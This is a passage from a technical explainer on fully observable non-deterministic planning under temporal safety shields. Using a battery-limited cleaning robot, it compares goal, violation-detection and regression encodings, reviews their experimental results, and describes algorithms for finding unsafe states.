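The number of traces also grows quickly. On each trip, the cautious robot's scrub either works or fails, and the journey home uses 1 or 2 units of battery. If the scrub first works on trip *k*, there are 2ᵏ possible traces, one for each combination of battery use on the journeys home. This means 1,024 traces end on the tenth trip alone, and every one has to obey the rule. The planner does not need to list them, because a failed trip always ends with a charge that brings the robot back to (dock, dirty, 5). For the battery rule, checking one trip from that state is enough.

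### Looking one step ahead is not enough

Forbidding every action that might break the rule immediately does not protect the robot. Suppose it has capacity 5, has scrubbed once without success and is in the room with 3 units. A second scrub would leave it with 2, which the rule allows whether or not the scrub works. But the robot could then no longer guarantee that it will follow the rule, because the trip home might use 2.

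If the second scrub worked, Return would be the only possible action, and a one-step check would forbid it. If the scrub failed, the check would allow a third scrub. That would leave 1 unit, and the check would then forbid every action. The robot should have gone home earlier, when it had 3 units.

| Battery in the room | Rule broken now? | Can the robot still guarantee compliance? |
|---|---|---|
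| 4 | no | yes, by returning now or after one scrub |
| 3 | no | yes, but only by returning now |
| 2 | no | no, because Return may use both units |
| 1 | no | no, because every action uses the last unit |
| 0 | yes | no |

States with an empty battery are fail states, in which the rule is already broken. A state is *unsafe* if no policy starting there is guaranteed to avoid fail states. So all room states with 2 units of battery or fewer are unsafe, although the rule is broken only in those with 0.

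Checking two steps ahead would be enough in this small task, but no fixed number of steps is enough for every task. If the way home took ten moves that each used 1 unit, a robot that set out with 10 units would obey the rule for nine moves and break it on the tenth. A planner would need to look at least ten steps ahead to find the problem before the robot left.

Classical planning also has states that lead to a later violation, as the traps show, but a classical state is safe if at least one route from it reaches the goal without breaking the rule. A state in a FOND problem can have such a route and still be unsafe, because the robot cannot choose which outcome an action will have. For example, if the robot is in the clean room with 2 units of battery left, it can finish the task without a violation if the trip home uses little charge, but a trip that uses more would drain the battery.

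Classical methods for recognising hopeless states are therefore only partly useful here. Applied to a determinized problem, they can identify states that have no compliant route to the goal even with the most favourable outcomes. No policy can succeed from such a state, so a FOND planner can safely discard it. But these methods miss states such as (room, clean, 2), where success depends on luck.

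### Fairness does not excuse a violation

Fairness restricts only what happens infinitely often, so it rules out endless failure to clean the room but not an unlucky trip home. In *Planning under LTL Environment Specifications*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2019) therefore count every finite trace as fair, as do De Giacomo and Rubin. Camacho and colleagues build the same idea into their definition of a solution for goals on finite traces, which requires each execution either to be finite and satisfy the temporal formula or to be infinite and unfair.

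Retrying makes success certain in the long run, but every retry is another opportunity to break the rule. A FOND model has no probabilities, but suppose that each outcome of Scrub and Return had probability one half. A robot with capacity 4 that makes one scrub per trip and recharges after every failure will reach the goal with probability 1. But every trip home starts with 2 units and has an even chance of using both, which breaks the rule. The robot finishes on trip *k* without a violation only if the scrub fails *k* − 1 times and then works, and none of the *k* trips home uses both units. This has probability (1/2)ᵏ × (1/2)ᵏ, and the sum over all *k* is one third. The robot therefore breaks the rule with probability two thirds.

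The same argument applies to deadlines. Suppose the room must be clean from instant 40 on. The shield for this rule is "if at least 40 steps have passed, then *clean*", where the condition is written as *true* with forty Y operators in front. In a classical problem, the planner only has to find a short enough plan. The cleaning robot can't guarantee any deadline, however late, because every scrub before it might fail. If each scrub has an even chance of success, the cautious robot would make ten attempts by instant 40 and miss the deadline with probability 1 in 1,024. A shield does not allow even this risk, though it may be acceptable in practice.

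In one of their proofs, De Giacomo and Rubin add a counter to the domain. The counter rises with every action, and no further action is possible once it reaches a fixed limit. Every trace is then finite and therefore fair, so a policy that succeeds on every fair trace succeeds on every trace. A limit on the total number of steps thus turns a strong-cyclic problem into a strong one. The cleaning task has no strong solution, so no policy can guarantee finishing it within such a limit.

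A deadline is a problem when meeting it depends on an action that may fail any number of times. The interval rule, which requires a full battery at least once every four states, is also a deadline, but it causes no difficulty because it depends on Return and Charge. Return always brings the robot to the dock, whichever of its two outcomes occurs, and Charge always works.

### Rules that interfere with retries

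A rule can also make retrying impossible. The no-return rule requires the robot to stay away from the dock until the room is clean. If scrubbing always worked, a robot with capacity 5 could obey both this rule and the battery rule by going out, scrubbing once and returning to the dock with 1 or 2 units of charge left.

The rule would also be harmless if scrubbing could fail but used no energy. The robot could then stay in the room and scrub until it succeeded, and fairness would ensure that it eventually did.

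When scrubs use energy and can fail, no policy can guarantee reaching the goal under both rules. The battery rule forces the robot to go home when 3 units are left, and the no-return rule forbids it to go home while the room is dirty. A larger battery only postpones the conflict. With capacity 100, the robot arrives with 99 units and can scrub 96 times before it must go home, but all 96 scrubs may fail. The no-return rule alone would make the task unsolvable, because 99 failures would leave the robot stranded in the room. The cautious policy worked only because the robot could go home, recharge and try again, which the no-return rule forbids.

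A charging point in the room would restore it. The robot could follow this policy there:

- If the battery is not full, charge.
- If it is full and the room is dirty, scrub.
- If it is full and the room is clean, return.

This policy obeys both rules and reaches the goal on every fair trace. It works even with a battery capacity of 3. The robot arrives with 2 units, charges to 3, scrubs down to 2 and charges again, repeating the scrub and charge until the room is clean. It then leaves for home with a full battery and arrives with at least 1 unit.

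Bonassi and colleagues tested a similar combination by applying their precondition rule to the cleaning domain, where failed attempts also drain the battery. The robot can recharge on certain tiles, and their best method found a compliant strong-cyclic policy for all six test problems with this rule. So whether a rule is too strict depends on the rest of the domain, including the other rules and where the robot can recover from a failure.

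### Staying safe and finishing safely

At capacity 4, the robot cannot finish the job without risking a violation, but it can avoid one by staying at the dock and charging forever. It can even go to the room and return at once, arriving with 1 or 2 units. The starting state (dock, dirty, 4) is therefore not unsafe.

A *dead end* is a state from which no policy can guarantee reaching the goal while complying with the safety rule. Every unsafe state is a dead end, because a policy with that guarantee would also avoid every fail state. The starting state is also a dead end, even though it is safe.

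| State, capacity 4 | Unsafe? | Dead end? |
|---|---|---|
| (dock, dirty, 4) | no, the robot can keep charging | yes |
| (room, dirty, 3) | no, the robot can return now | yes |
| (room, clean, 2) | yes, Return may use both units | yes |
| (dock, clean, 1) | no, the task is finished | no |

In a shield-compliant strong-cyclic policy, every outcome of each action must lead to a state from which the policy can continue without breaking the rule, and at least one outcome must bring the goal closer. At capacity 5, scrubbing with 4 units left meets both conditions, because the robot can get home after either outcome and one of them leaves the room clean. At capacity 4, the only action that brings the goal closer is a scrub that leaves the robot in an unsafe state.

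De Giacomo and Rubin describe planning under fairness in a similar way. The agent should stay in a "safe area" from which it can reach the goal under some outcomes of its actions. "Safe" here means only that the goal remains possible. A planner can add the safety rule by treating every state that violates it as one from which the goal is unreachable.

### How much harder is the computation?

The need to prepare for every outcome also affects computational complexity, which measures how the time or memory needed to solve the hardest problems grows with their size. The complexity class PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with memory polynomial in the input size. EXPTIME allows time exponential in a polynomial of the input size, and 2EXPTIME allows doubly exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other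 problem in it.

The table combines results from De Giacomo and Rubin with those from De Giacomo and colleagues' 2022 paper on PPLTL goals. The size of a domain is its number of fluents. A domain with *n* fluents can have 2ⁿ states.

| Type of goal | Classical planning | FOND planning, by size of domain | FOND planning, by size of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a state | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | polynomial |
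| LTLf formula | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| PPLTL formula | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

The figures for FOND planning are the same for strong and strong-cyclic solutions.

An algorithm can decide whether a classical plan exists by following one trace at a time and remembering little more than the current state, even if the plan is exponentially long. In FOND planning, an action can have several outcomes, and the agent needs a next action for each of them. De Giacomo and Rubin treat this as a game between the agent and its environment. After writing out all the states, they can solve the game in time linear in the number of states for strong solutions and quadratic for strong-cyclic ones. The total running time is exponential in the size of the domain because the number of states is.

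The choice of temporal logic affects the complexity class in FOND planning but not in classical planning. A FOND planner needs a deterministic automaton or something equivalent, which can be exponentially larger for LTLf than for PPLTL.

De Giacomo and Rubin prove that the doubly exponential complexity of LTLf goals can be unavoidable. In their example, the agent sees a stream of words, each *n* bits long, then a marker, and then one last word. It must accept if the last word appeared before the marker and reject otherwise, so at the marker it has to remember exactly which words it has seen. There are 2ⁿ possible words, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible sets of words to distinguish. For 5-bit words, that is more than 4 billion sets, but the length of the LTLf formula for this task grows only with the square of *n*.

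A PPLTL formula for this task would have to be about 2ⁿ symbols long, because a PPLTL formula of length *m* has an automaton with at most about 2ᵐ states.

Bonassi and colleagues prove that a shield φ is equivalent to adding H φ to the goal, so these results carry over to shields. The new formula is slightly longer, so planning with a PPLTL shield takes at most exponential time in the size of the domain and the shield. Shielded FOND planning is also at least as hard as ordinary FOND planning, because the shield may be *true*. It is therefore EXPTIME-complete, like FOND planning without a shield. For the same reason, adding a PPLTL shield to a classical problem leaves it in PSPACE.

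The worst-case complexity rises from PSPACE to EXPTIME because outcomes are unpredictable, not because of the shield. A particular shield can still add many states, since each monitor fluent may double their number. The cleaning task has 24 states under the battery rule, which needs no monitor, and at most 48 under the no-return rule, which needs one. LTLf goals also often require less computation than the worst case. De Giacomo and Rubin point out that many formulas used in practice, including the DECLARE patterns for business processes, have very small deterministic automata.

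## How can a planner be made to obey a shield, and which method works best?

An ordinary FOND planner takes a domain and a goal as input and has no separate place for a shield. Bonassi and colleagues therefore rewrite a shielded problem as an ordinary FOND problem. They give three ways of doing this:

- The *goal encoding* adds "the shield has always held" to the goal.
- The *violation-detection encoding* lets the agent act only while the shield holds.
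- The *regression encoding* rules out an action in any state where one of its outcomes would break the shield.

Regression leaves the planner the fewest states to search, but violation detection solved the most problems in their tests.

All three encodings use monitor fluents and axioms to track the shield, so that a derived fact, val(φ), is true in a state exactly when the shield φ is true of the trace so far. To compare the encodings, we use the robot with capacity 5 under the battery rule ¬*empty*. Suppose it is in the clean room with 2 units left and is about to take Return. This action can lead to (dock, clean, 1), which completes the task, or to (dock, clean, 0), which breaks the rule.

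### Adding the shield to the goal

The goal encoding leaves all preconditions unchanged and replaces the goal *G* with *G* ∧ H φ, where H φ ("historically φ") means that φ has been true at every instant so far. Bonassi and colleagues use this encoding as their baseline because any method for PPLTL goals can handle the new goal. It needs one more monitor fluent than the other two encodings, to store whether the shield was false at an earlier instant.

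With this encoding, the robot may take Return with 2 units left. If the trip uses both, the room is clean and the robot is docked, but H ¬*empty* is false, so the robot has not reached the new goal. It never will, because no later action can change the past. The robot can still charge, go back to the room and return again, so the planner may waste time exploring these continuations.

### Stopping at the first violation

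The violation-detection encoding adds the shield to every precondition and to the goal:

Pre′(*a*) = Pre(*a*) ∧ val(φ), for every action *a*

*G*′ = *G* ∧ val(φ)

The robot may still take Return with 2 units left, because the battery is not empty yet. But in (dock, clean, 0) the shield is false, so every action, including Charge, has a false precondition. This state is not a goal state either, so this branch of the search ends.

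The goal has to include the shield because preconditions are checked only in states where the agent acts, and the agent does not act in the last state. Without the shield in the goal, the planner would accept (dock, clean, 0) as a success. The goal does not need to cover earlier states, since a violation there would have stopped the agent from continuing.

### Checking every outcome beforehand

The third encoding prevents violations by using regression to check, before an action, whether the shield will be true after it. Given an action and a condition that should be true afterwards, regression computes the weakest condition that must be true beforehand, which is the one that holds in exactly the states from which the action gives the desired result.

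Rintanen, in *Regression for Classical and Nondeterministic Planning* (2008), defines the operation as a substitution. Take one outcome *e* of an action and a fluent *f*. Let Γ(*f*) be the condition under which *e* makes *f* true, and Γ(¬*f*) the condition under which *e* makes *f* false. Then *f* is true after the outcome exactly when the following formula is true before it:

Γ(*f*) ∨ (*f* ∧ ¬Γ(¬*f*))

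This expression is true if the outcome makes *f* true, or if *f* is already true and the outcome does not make it false. To regress a formula through *e*, we replace each fluent in it with the corresponding expression. Rintanen traces the idea to program verification, where Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra used similar substitutions to reason about assignments to variables.

We regress ¬*empty* through the two outcomes of Return. If the trip uses 1 unit, it empties the battery when the level is 1, so Γ(*empty*) is *level1*. Return never charges the battery, so Γ(¬*empty*) is false. The fluent *empty* therefore becomes *level1* ∨ *empty*, and ¬*empty* becomes ¬*level1* ∧ ¬*empty*, which means the battery must hold at least 2 units. If the trip uses 2 units, Γ(*empty*) is *level1* ∨ *level2*, so the battery must hold at least 3.

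The agent cannot choose the outcome, so both conditions must be true. Rintanen proves that the conjunction of the regressed formulas, one for each outcome, is true in exactly those states from which every possible successor satisfies the original formula. For Return, the conjunction is "battery at least 3". The same calculation for the other actions gives these preconditions:

| Action | Battery required originally | Battery required after regression |
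|---|---|---|
| Go | at least 1 | at least 2 |
| Scrub | at least 1 | at least 2 |
| Return | at least 1 | at least 3 |
| Charge | any level | any level |

With 2 units left in the room, the robot may no longer take Return at all.

A shield with temporal operators also contains monitor fluents, which are easy to regress. "Yesterday ψ" will be true in the next state exactly when ψ is true now, so the encoding replaces the monitor fluent "Y ψ" with val(ψ). For φ S ψ ("φ since ψ"), the regressed formula is true exactly when ψ will be true in the next state, or φ will be true there and φ S ψ is true now.

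The no-return rule, (*docked* ∧ Y ¬*docked*) → *clean*, is an example. Return makes *docked* true, so regression replaces *docked* with *true*. It replaces the monitor "Y ¬*docked*" with ¬*docked*, which is also true because the robot is still in the room before it returns. Return does not affect *clean*, so the formula reduces to *clean*, and Return gains the precondition that the room is clean. For the other three actions, the regressed formula is true whenever the robot can take them, so it does not restrict them.

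In general, if an action has outcomes *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ, its new precondition is

Pre′(*a*) = Pre(*a*) ∧ val₁(φ) ∧ … ∧ valₙ(φ)

where valᵢ(φ) is true when outcome *e*ᵢ would leave the shield true. The goal remains *G*. The encoding also checks the shield in the initial state separately, because no action leads to that state.

For our robot's trip home, the encodings compare as follows:

| | Goal encoding | Violation detection | Regression |
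|---|---|---|---|
| Battery required for Return | at least 1 | at least 1 | at least 3 |
| Goal | clean, docked, battery never empty so far | clean, docked, battery not empty now | clean, docked |
| What happens after a return that empties the battery | the robot can act but cannot reach the goal | the robot cannot act | no such return is possible |

### The same solutions with fewer states

Bonassi and colleagues prove that each encoded problem has a strong solution exactly when the original problem has a shield-compliant strong solution, and likewise for strong-cyclic solutions.

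One direction of the proof is the same for all three encodings. A shield-compliant policy never reaches a state that violates the shield, so it never takes an action with a possible outcome that would violate it. The policy therefore satisfies the extra preconditions and the stricter goals.

For the other direction, we have to show that a solution to an encoded problem always obeys the shield:

- In the goal encoding, every trace that reaches the goal has obeyed the shield throughout. Unfair traces obey it too, since any violation on one could also begin a fair trace.
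- In the violation-detection encoding, the preconditions guarantee the shield in every state where the agent acts, and the goal guarantees it in the last state.
- In the regression encoding, the initial state has passed its own check, and every later state is an outcome of an action whose outcomes all comply.

The encodings differ in how many other states the planner may have to examine. The cleaning task is small enough to count these states. The table includes every state that some sequence of actions and outcomes can reach, including those reached only if the robot continues after finishing the task. In the goal encoding, two states with the same location, room condition and battery level count separately if the battery has previously been empty in only one of them.

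| Encoding | Reachable states | Rule already broken | Rule intact, but dead end | Success can still be guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 40 | 24 | 4 | 12 |
| Violation detection | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Regression | 16 | 0 | 4 | 12 |

The last column is the same for all three methods because they have the same solutions. The goal encoding is large because a robot that returns with an empty battery can recharge and visit every location and battery level again with the rule already broken. Violation detection keeps only the four states in which the battery has just become empty, and regression removes those too.

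The order is the same in every problem. Any state the agent can reach under regression is also reachable under violation detection, and any state reachable under violation detection has a counterpart in the goal encoding, but the reverse need not be true.

### The dead ends that regression leaves

Regression does not remove the four dead ends in the table, because it looks only one step ahead. These are the states where the robot is in the room, clean or dirty, with 1 or 2 units left.

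The planner has to find them by search. In (room, dirty, 3), regression still permits Scrub, which may lead to (room, clean, 2). That state is not a goal state and has no available action, so the planner discards Scrub and tries Return. Return leads to the dock, where the robot can charge, and this gives the cautious policy.

The search is short here, but in other domains the planner may have to work back many steps from a blocked action to the choice that led to it.

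### Planning while acting

In offline planning, the planner completes the whole policy before the agent acts. A violation during the search is harmless because it happens only in the planner's model and the planner can try another action. In online planning, the agent plans for a short time, acts, observes the result and plans again. If the robot has already taken Return and drained its battery, the planner cannot undo the violation by discarding that branch.

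Bonassi and colleagues therefore say that blocking actions beforehand becomes necessary in online planning. Violation detection would let the robot take Return with 2 units and stop it only after it had broken the rule, whereas regression would keep it in the room.

Regression alone is not enough for an online agent. It would let the robot scrub in (room, dirty, 3) and get stuck in a state where it has not yet broken the rule but cannot continue without breaking it or risking a violation. The agent must also look far enough ahead to avoid such states or have a list of them computed in advance.

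### The experiment

Bonassi and colleagues tested the encodings on 56 problems from three domains. They gave each run 900 seconds and 8 GB of memory.

- *Cleaning* has 24 problems, made by combining six layouts with four kinds of shield. The robot moves through rooms of nine tiles each and can charge only on certain tiles.
- *Blocks* has 16 problems. A robot arm has to take apart a tower and put every block on the table. It can pick up one or two blocks at a time. One shield forbids holding two blocks, and the other requires certain blocks to reach the table before others.
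- *Coffee* has 16 problems. A robot makes coffee in a kitchen and takes it to offices, but may spill it on the way. One shield forbids entering an office that already has its coffee. The other requires the robot to be holding coffee at least once every four states.

All the runs used the planner myND, set to look for strong-cyclic solutions. It searches with LAO*, which builds a policy by repeatedly expanding states that the current partial policy can reach. Expanding a state means generating its possible successors. A heuristic, a quick estimate of the distance to the goal, guides the choice of actions.

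The goal encoding solved 31 of the 56 problems, violation detection 52 and regression 47. The table gives some of the results, with the encodings in the same order.

| Domain and shield | Problems | Solved | Average time in seconds | Average states expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning, keep two battery levels | 6 | 6 / 6 / 5 | 101 / 24 / 106 | 3,407 / 746 / 560 |
| Cleaning, full battery every four states | 6 | 4 / 6 / 6 | 235 / 13 / 82 | 6,228 / 900 / 668 |
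| Blocks, never hold two | 8 | 2 / 8 / 8 | 3 / 2 / 24 | 298 / 6 / 6 |
| Blocks, fixed order | 8 | 0 / 4 / 5 | – / 4 / 48 | – / 12 / 11 |
| Coffee, do not re-enter served offices | 8 | 5 / 8 / 6 | 43 / 7 / 89 | 3,416 / 663 / 698 |

Violation detection clearly outperformed the goal encoding. It solved every problem that the goal encoding solved and 21 more, and it expanded fewer states in all but one of the problems that both solved. Bonassi and colleagues report an average reduction of one to two orders of magnitude, but most of their own averages are smaller. The goal encoding solved problems in seven of the eight combinations of domain and shield. In six of these, violation detection reduced the number of expanded states by a factor of between 2.5 and 7. In the seventh, which used the rule against holding two blocks, the factor was about 50.

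The averages also appear to cover only problems that every encoding with results in that row could solve. For example, violation detection solved six problems in the cleaning task with the two-level rule, but its average of 746.2 expanded states fits a set of five. The times therefore describe the easier problems, and the number of problems solved better shows how the encodings handle hard ones.

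The three encodings usually produced policies of about the same size. The main exception was the cleaning task with the four-state rule, where policies averaged 76.5 in size with regression and about 60.5 with the other two.

### Why regression was slower

Regression usually expanded fewer states than violation detection, but the reduction was modest. The largest average reduction was 35 per cent, in the coffee domain with the four-state rule. The reduction was also small for the cleaning robot, where regression removed only 4 of 20 states. Violation detection already stops each branch at its first violation, so regression can directly remove only the violating states at the ends of branches.

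But regression makes the problem description much larger. Violation detection needs one axiom for each subformula of the shield. Regression needs those axioms plus another set of the same size for every outcome of every action, because each outcome changes the fluents differently. In our small task, the battery rule ¬*empty* has two subformulas, *empty* and ¬*empty*, so violation detection adds 2 axioms. The four actions have six outcomes in total, so regression adds 2 + 6 × 2 = 14 axioms.

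The gap was far wider in the experiment, where a domain has separate actions for different tiles, blocks or offices. Bonassi and colleagues report an average of up to 17,332 added axioms for regression and 41 for violation detection. The planner has to process all the axioms before the search and evaluate them during it.

With the rule against holding two blocks, myND expanded an average of six states under both encodings, but the total time was 2 seconds with violation detection and more than 24 with regression, so a longer search does not explain the difference. For the cleaning task with the two-level battery rule, dividing total time by expanded states gives about 32 milliseconds per state with violation detection and 189 with regression. To match violation detection's total time, regression would have had to avoid more than four fifths of the states, but it avoided only a quarter.

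On small problems, regression was even slower than the goal encoding. With a time limit below about 46 seconds, the goal encoding would have solved more problems than regression. With longer limits, regression solved more, because the number of hopeless states in the goal encoding grows quickly with problem size.

Fewer reachable states do not guarantee a shorter search. In the coffee domain with the rule about served offices, the planner expanded slightly more states with regression than with violation detection. The planner does not visit every reachable state, and a different encoding can change the heuristic's estimates, which determine the order of its visits.

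Some of the overhead of regression may be avoidable. For the no-return rule, the only useful new precondition is that the room must be clean before Return, so an encoder could simplify the formula once and drop the checks on the other actions. This would help less with a rule such as "full battery at least once every four states", whose monitor fluents can change at every step, whatever the agent does.

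### How general are these results?

The result depends on one planner, myND. Bonassi and colleagues chose it because it supports both axioms and conditional effects, which occur only if a given condition is true and are used to update the monitor fluents. Many FOND planners lack one of these features or support it only in part. When Bonassi and colleagues tested PPLTL goals in 2023, PRP did not support axioms, and Paladinus did not support conditional effects whose conditions contain "or". Paladinus could run their encoding with axioms, so it could probably run violation detection too, but the 2024 experiment did not include Paladinus.

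Newer solvers may not fill this gap. The formal model of *FONDANT* has no axioms or conditional effects, so the shield encodings would need a further translation to fit it. In 2025, De Giacomo, Di Stasio and Parretti presented syft4fond, which solves FOND problems with techniques from reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller from a logical specification. Its running time may depend on different features of a problem than myND's does, so the ranking found with myND may not hold for syft4fond.

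The choice of heuristic also matters. The experiment used the heuristic from the classical planner FF, which estimates the distance to the goal by ignoring that actions can make facts false. Under the regression encoding, it puts (room, dirty, 3) only two steps from the goal, scrubbing and then returning, because it ignores that scrubbing takes the battery below the 3 units needed for Return. A heuristic designed for shields might account for the robot's need to go home first. Bonassi and colleagues leave such heuristics to future work, and a good one could change which encoding is fastest.

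The set of problems is also small. Violation detection beat regression by five problems out of 56, but regression did better on one of the eight combinations, the blocks with a fixed order. Bonassi and colleagues designed the shields and the cleaning domain themselves. They measured the time to find a policy, so the results do not show which encoding is best at proving that no compliant policy exists. This omission may matter, because classical planners benefited most from recognising hopeless states when a problem had no solution.

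### A later comparison for predictable actions

*Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) compared similar ideas in classical planning, with rules written as PDDL3 constraints. About half the rules in its main test were safety rules, and the rest were intermediate goals.

They wanted to avoid *grounding*, which replaces a general action such as "pick up block *x*" with a separate action for each block. Grounding can make a problem enormous. The existing regression tool TCORE, which needs it, produced problems with about 21,000 actions on average and up to 411,000. The two new tools keep the general actions and produced problems with 7 or 8 actions on average:

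- LiftedTCORE uses regression, so it blocks an action that would break a rule.
- LCC allows the action and blocks everything after it, as violation detection does. It adds a final action that checks the last state.

On 280 problems with an average of one rule each, the classical planner LAMA solved 246 with LCC, 245 with TCORE and 238 with LiftedTCORE. A fourth tool, which translates the rules into automata, reached 158, partly because it could not handle two of the seven domains.

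Blocking after the violation again led to slightly more solved problems, but regression was usually faster. Of the 234 problems that LAMA solved with both new tools, it was faster with LiftedTCORE on 161. Regression also usually reduced the search, sometimes greatly. In a quantum-circuit domain, LAMA expanded an average of 224 states with LiftedTCORE and 408,214 with LCC. In a labyrinth domain the order was reversed, with 1,453 states for LiftedTCORE and 770 for LCC on the simpler rules.

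Regression did best when the rules named particular objects, such as "robot 3 must never be on this square". When the rules contained "for all" or "there exists", regression produced longer formulas, which slowed the planner down. The longest formula in a problem had 26 atoms on average with LiftedTCORE and 18 with LCC.

Mantenoglou and colleagues also ran the tools on an older set of problems, some of which have hundreds of rules. The ranking changed completely:

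| Tool | Method | Solved, one rule on average | Solved, often many rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCC | block after a violation, no grounding | 246 | 49 |
| LiftedTCORE | regression, no grounding | 238 | 39 |
| TCORE | regression with grounding | 245 | 227 |
| LTL-C | automata, no grounding | 158 | 161 |

When there are many rules, both new tools attach long conditions to a few general actions, and LAMA often ran out of memory before the search began. TCORE uses separate actions for particular objects, and each rule affects only a few of these actions, so most need no change. The automata tool also did fairly well, mainly because it uses axioms to break long formulas into short pieces.

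Regression therefore works well when each action needs only a short extra condition, but it is slow when the planner has to process thousands of formulas that hardly reduce the search. Nondeterministic actions make it harder to keep these conditions short, because each additional outcome adds another formula to the precondition.

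## How can one tell from which states a violation can no longer be ruled out?

The regression encoding still lets the robot scrub with 3 units left, after which it may be unable to get home without emptying the battery. To avoid such mistakes, an agent must know which states are unsafe, meaning that no policy starting there is guaranteed to avoid a violation. An algorithm can find these states for any shield that has been converted into a set of states to avoid.

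### From a temporal rule to fail states

The monitor fluents of Bonassi and colleagues do this conversion by letting us evaluate the shield φ in the current state. We can then ignore the temporal operators and define the fail states as those in which val(φ) is false. A policy complies with the shield if and only if it never reaches a fail state.

Each monitor fluent can double the number of states. The battery rule needs no monitor, and its fail states are the 4 states with an empty battery. The interval rule ("full battery at least once every four states") needs three monitors, which raise the number of states from 24 to as many as 192. Under the no-return rule, 6 of the 48 states are fail states, one for each battery level the robot could have when it returns to the dock too early. Two of these can never occur, because a robot that has just returned has at most 3 units left.

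### The value of a state

In *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, Schmalz and Jain give each state a value, which is 0 if the state is safe and 1 if it is unsafe. They start with the value of a state *s* under a fixed policy π:

V^π(*s*) = 1 if *s* is a fail state, and otherwise the maximum of V^π(*s*′) over all *s*′ in *tr*(*s*, π(*s*))

The maximum means that one bad outcome is enough to make the policy unsafe in *s*. The value of the state itself, V\*(*s*), is the lowest value that any policy achieves there. To compute it, we set V to 1 for fail states and 0 for all others, and then repeatedly update every state that is not a fail state:

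V(*s*) ← min over actions *a* of (max over outcomes *s*′ in *tr*(*s*, *a*) of V(*s*′))

Each state takes the value of its best action, where an action's value is that of its worst outcome. Values can only change from 0 to 1, so the updates eventually stop.

The starting values matter because the equations can have more than one solution. If every state had the value 1, no update would change anything, so "everything is unsafe" is also a solution. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) traces this ambiguity to cycles. A robot that charges a full battery stays in the same state, so that state's value depends partly on itself. Starting from 0 gives the smallest solution, which is correct because a robot that charges forever never breaks the rule.

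The goal hardly matters in this calculation. A policy may stop at the goal, which the model can represent with an extra action that changes nothing, but the policy does not have to reach the goal. A safe state can therefore still be a dead end.

With a small change to the problem, an ordinary FOND planner can also determine whether a state is safe. Schmalz and Jain add an artificial goal as an extra possible outcome of every action taken outside the fail states, and they make the fail states impossible to leave. Under fairness, a policy that avoids the fail states eventually reaches the artificial goal, because each of its actions might lead there, while a policy that can enter a fail state can get stuck. The altered problem thus has a strong-cyclic solution exactly when the original starting state is safe.

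### A game against the outcomes

The minimum and maximum in the update rule can be read as the moves of two players. The agent picks an action, then an opponent picks the outcome, trying to reach a fail state. Computer scientists call this a reachability game from the opponent's side and a safety game from the agent's.

*Games on Graphs* (Giannetti, 2024) describes the standard way to solve such games. The method starts with the set of target positions and repeatedly adds positions where the player who wants to reach the target has a move into the set, and positions where the other player has no move that stays out of it. It stops when there is nothing left to add. For a planning problem, round *i* adds the states from which the opponent can force a violation in *i* actions but not in fewer.

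This theory shows that from an unsafe state, one fixed way of choosing outcomes defeats every policy. The definition of an unsafe state guarantees only that each policy has some outcomes that defeat it, and these could differ between policies. The theory also shows that neither player benefits from remembering earlier moves. If any policy can keep the agent safe, a memoryless one can, provided that the state includes the monitor fluents.

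Real outcomes do not have to be hostile for this reading to be correct, because fairness permits any finite run of bad luck.

### The unsafe states of the cleaning task

Here is the full calculation for the battery rule with capacity 5.

| Round | New unsafe states | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | the 4 states with an empty battery | the rule is already broken |
| 1 | (room, clean, 1) | Return, the only action, uses the last unit |
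| 1 | (room, dirty, 1) | Scrub and Return both use the last unit |
| 1 | (room, clean, 2) | Return, the only action, may use both units |
| 2 | (room, dirty, 2) | Return may use both units, and Scrub leads to a room state with 1 unit |
| 3 | none | |

The state (room, dirty, 2) takes an extra round because two actions are available in it. In round 1, Return already has value 1, since it may lead to an empty battery. But Scrub leads to (room, clean, 1) or (room, dirty, 1), which both still have value 0, so the minimum over the two actions is 0. In round 2, those states have value 1, and so does (room, dirty, 2).

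With 3 units in the dirty room, Scrub has the value 1 but Return has the value 0, so the state is safe. All other room states with at least 3 units and all dock states with some charge are also safe. In total, 16 states are safe and 8 are unsafe. An agent that knows the unsafe states has to look only one step ahead to stay safe, and many run-time shields rely on this.

If the robot must also obey the no-return rule, the calculation takes longer. Going home from a dirty room now breaks a rule immediately, so the robot can only scrub, and the scrub may fail. Being in the dirty room with 1 unit of battery becomes unsafe in round 1, with 2 units in round 2, and so on up to a full battery in round 5. Until the room is clean, the robot can therefore guarantee compliance only by never leaving the dock.

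### Working backward from failure

Updating all states in every round wastes effort, because most values do not change. Prop-U, one of the algorithms that Schmalz and Jain analyse, adapts a known method for reachability games and looks only at states that might be affected:

1. Put all fail states on a list.
2. Take a state off the list and find every action, in any state, that could lead to it. Mark those actions as bad.
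3. If all the actions of a state are now bad, mark the state as unsafe and add it to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

The algorithm adds each unsafe state to the list once, so its running time is at most proportional to the number of transitions (combinations of a state, an action and an outcome). This worst case is better than that of any other algorithm in the comparison.

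In practice, Prop-U fails at step 1, running out of memory before it has listed all the fail states. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, and a failure condition usually mentions only a few of them. Some of Schmalz and Jain's test problems have 80 integer variables with values up to 70, which allows more than 10¹⁴⁷ combinations. If failure depended on just one of these variables, the other 79 could take any values, and the algorithm would have to list every combination. Most of these states may be irrelevant to the agent's situation, and some may be impossible to reach, like the two fail states of the no-return rule in which the robot comes home with 4 or 5 units.

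A binary decision diagram avoids listing states individually by representing a set of them as a graph of yes-or-no tests. A condition such as "the battery is empty" therefore takes little space however many states satisfy it. Schmalz and Jain used regression to compute, from one diagram, the diagram for the states one step further back. The first diagram was small, but after a few steps the diagrams became too large for memory. The cleaning task illustrates a possible reason. Its initial condition, "battery at 0", involves only one quantity, but after two rounds the condition is "battery at 0, or in the room with at most 2 units", which links battery and location. With dozens of variables, each further step can link more of them, and a diagram may then need separate branches for very many combinations of values.

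### Searching forward from one state

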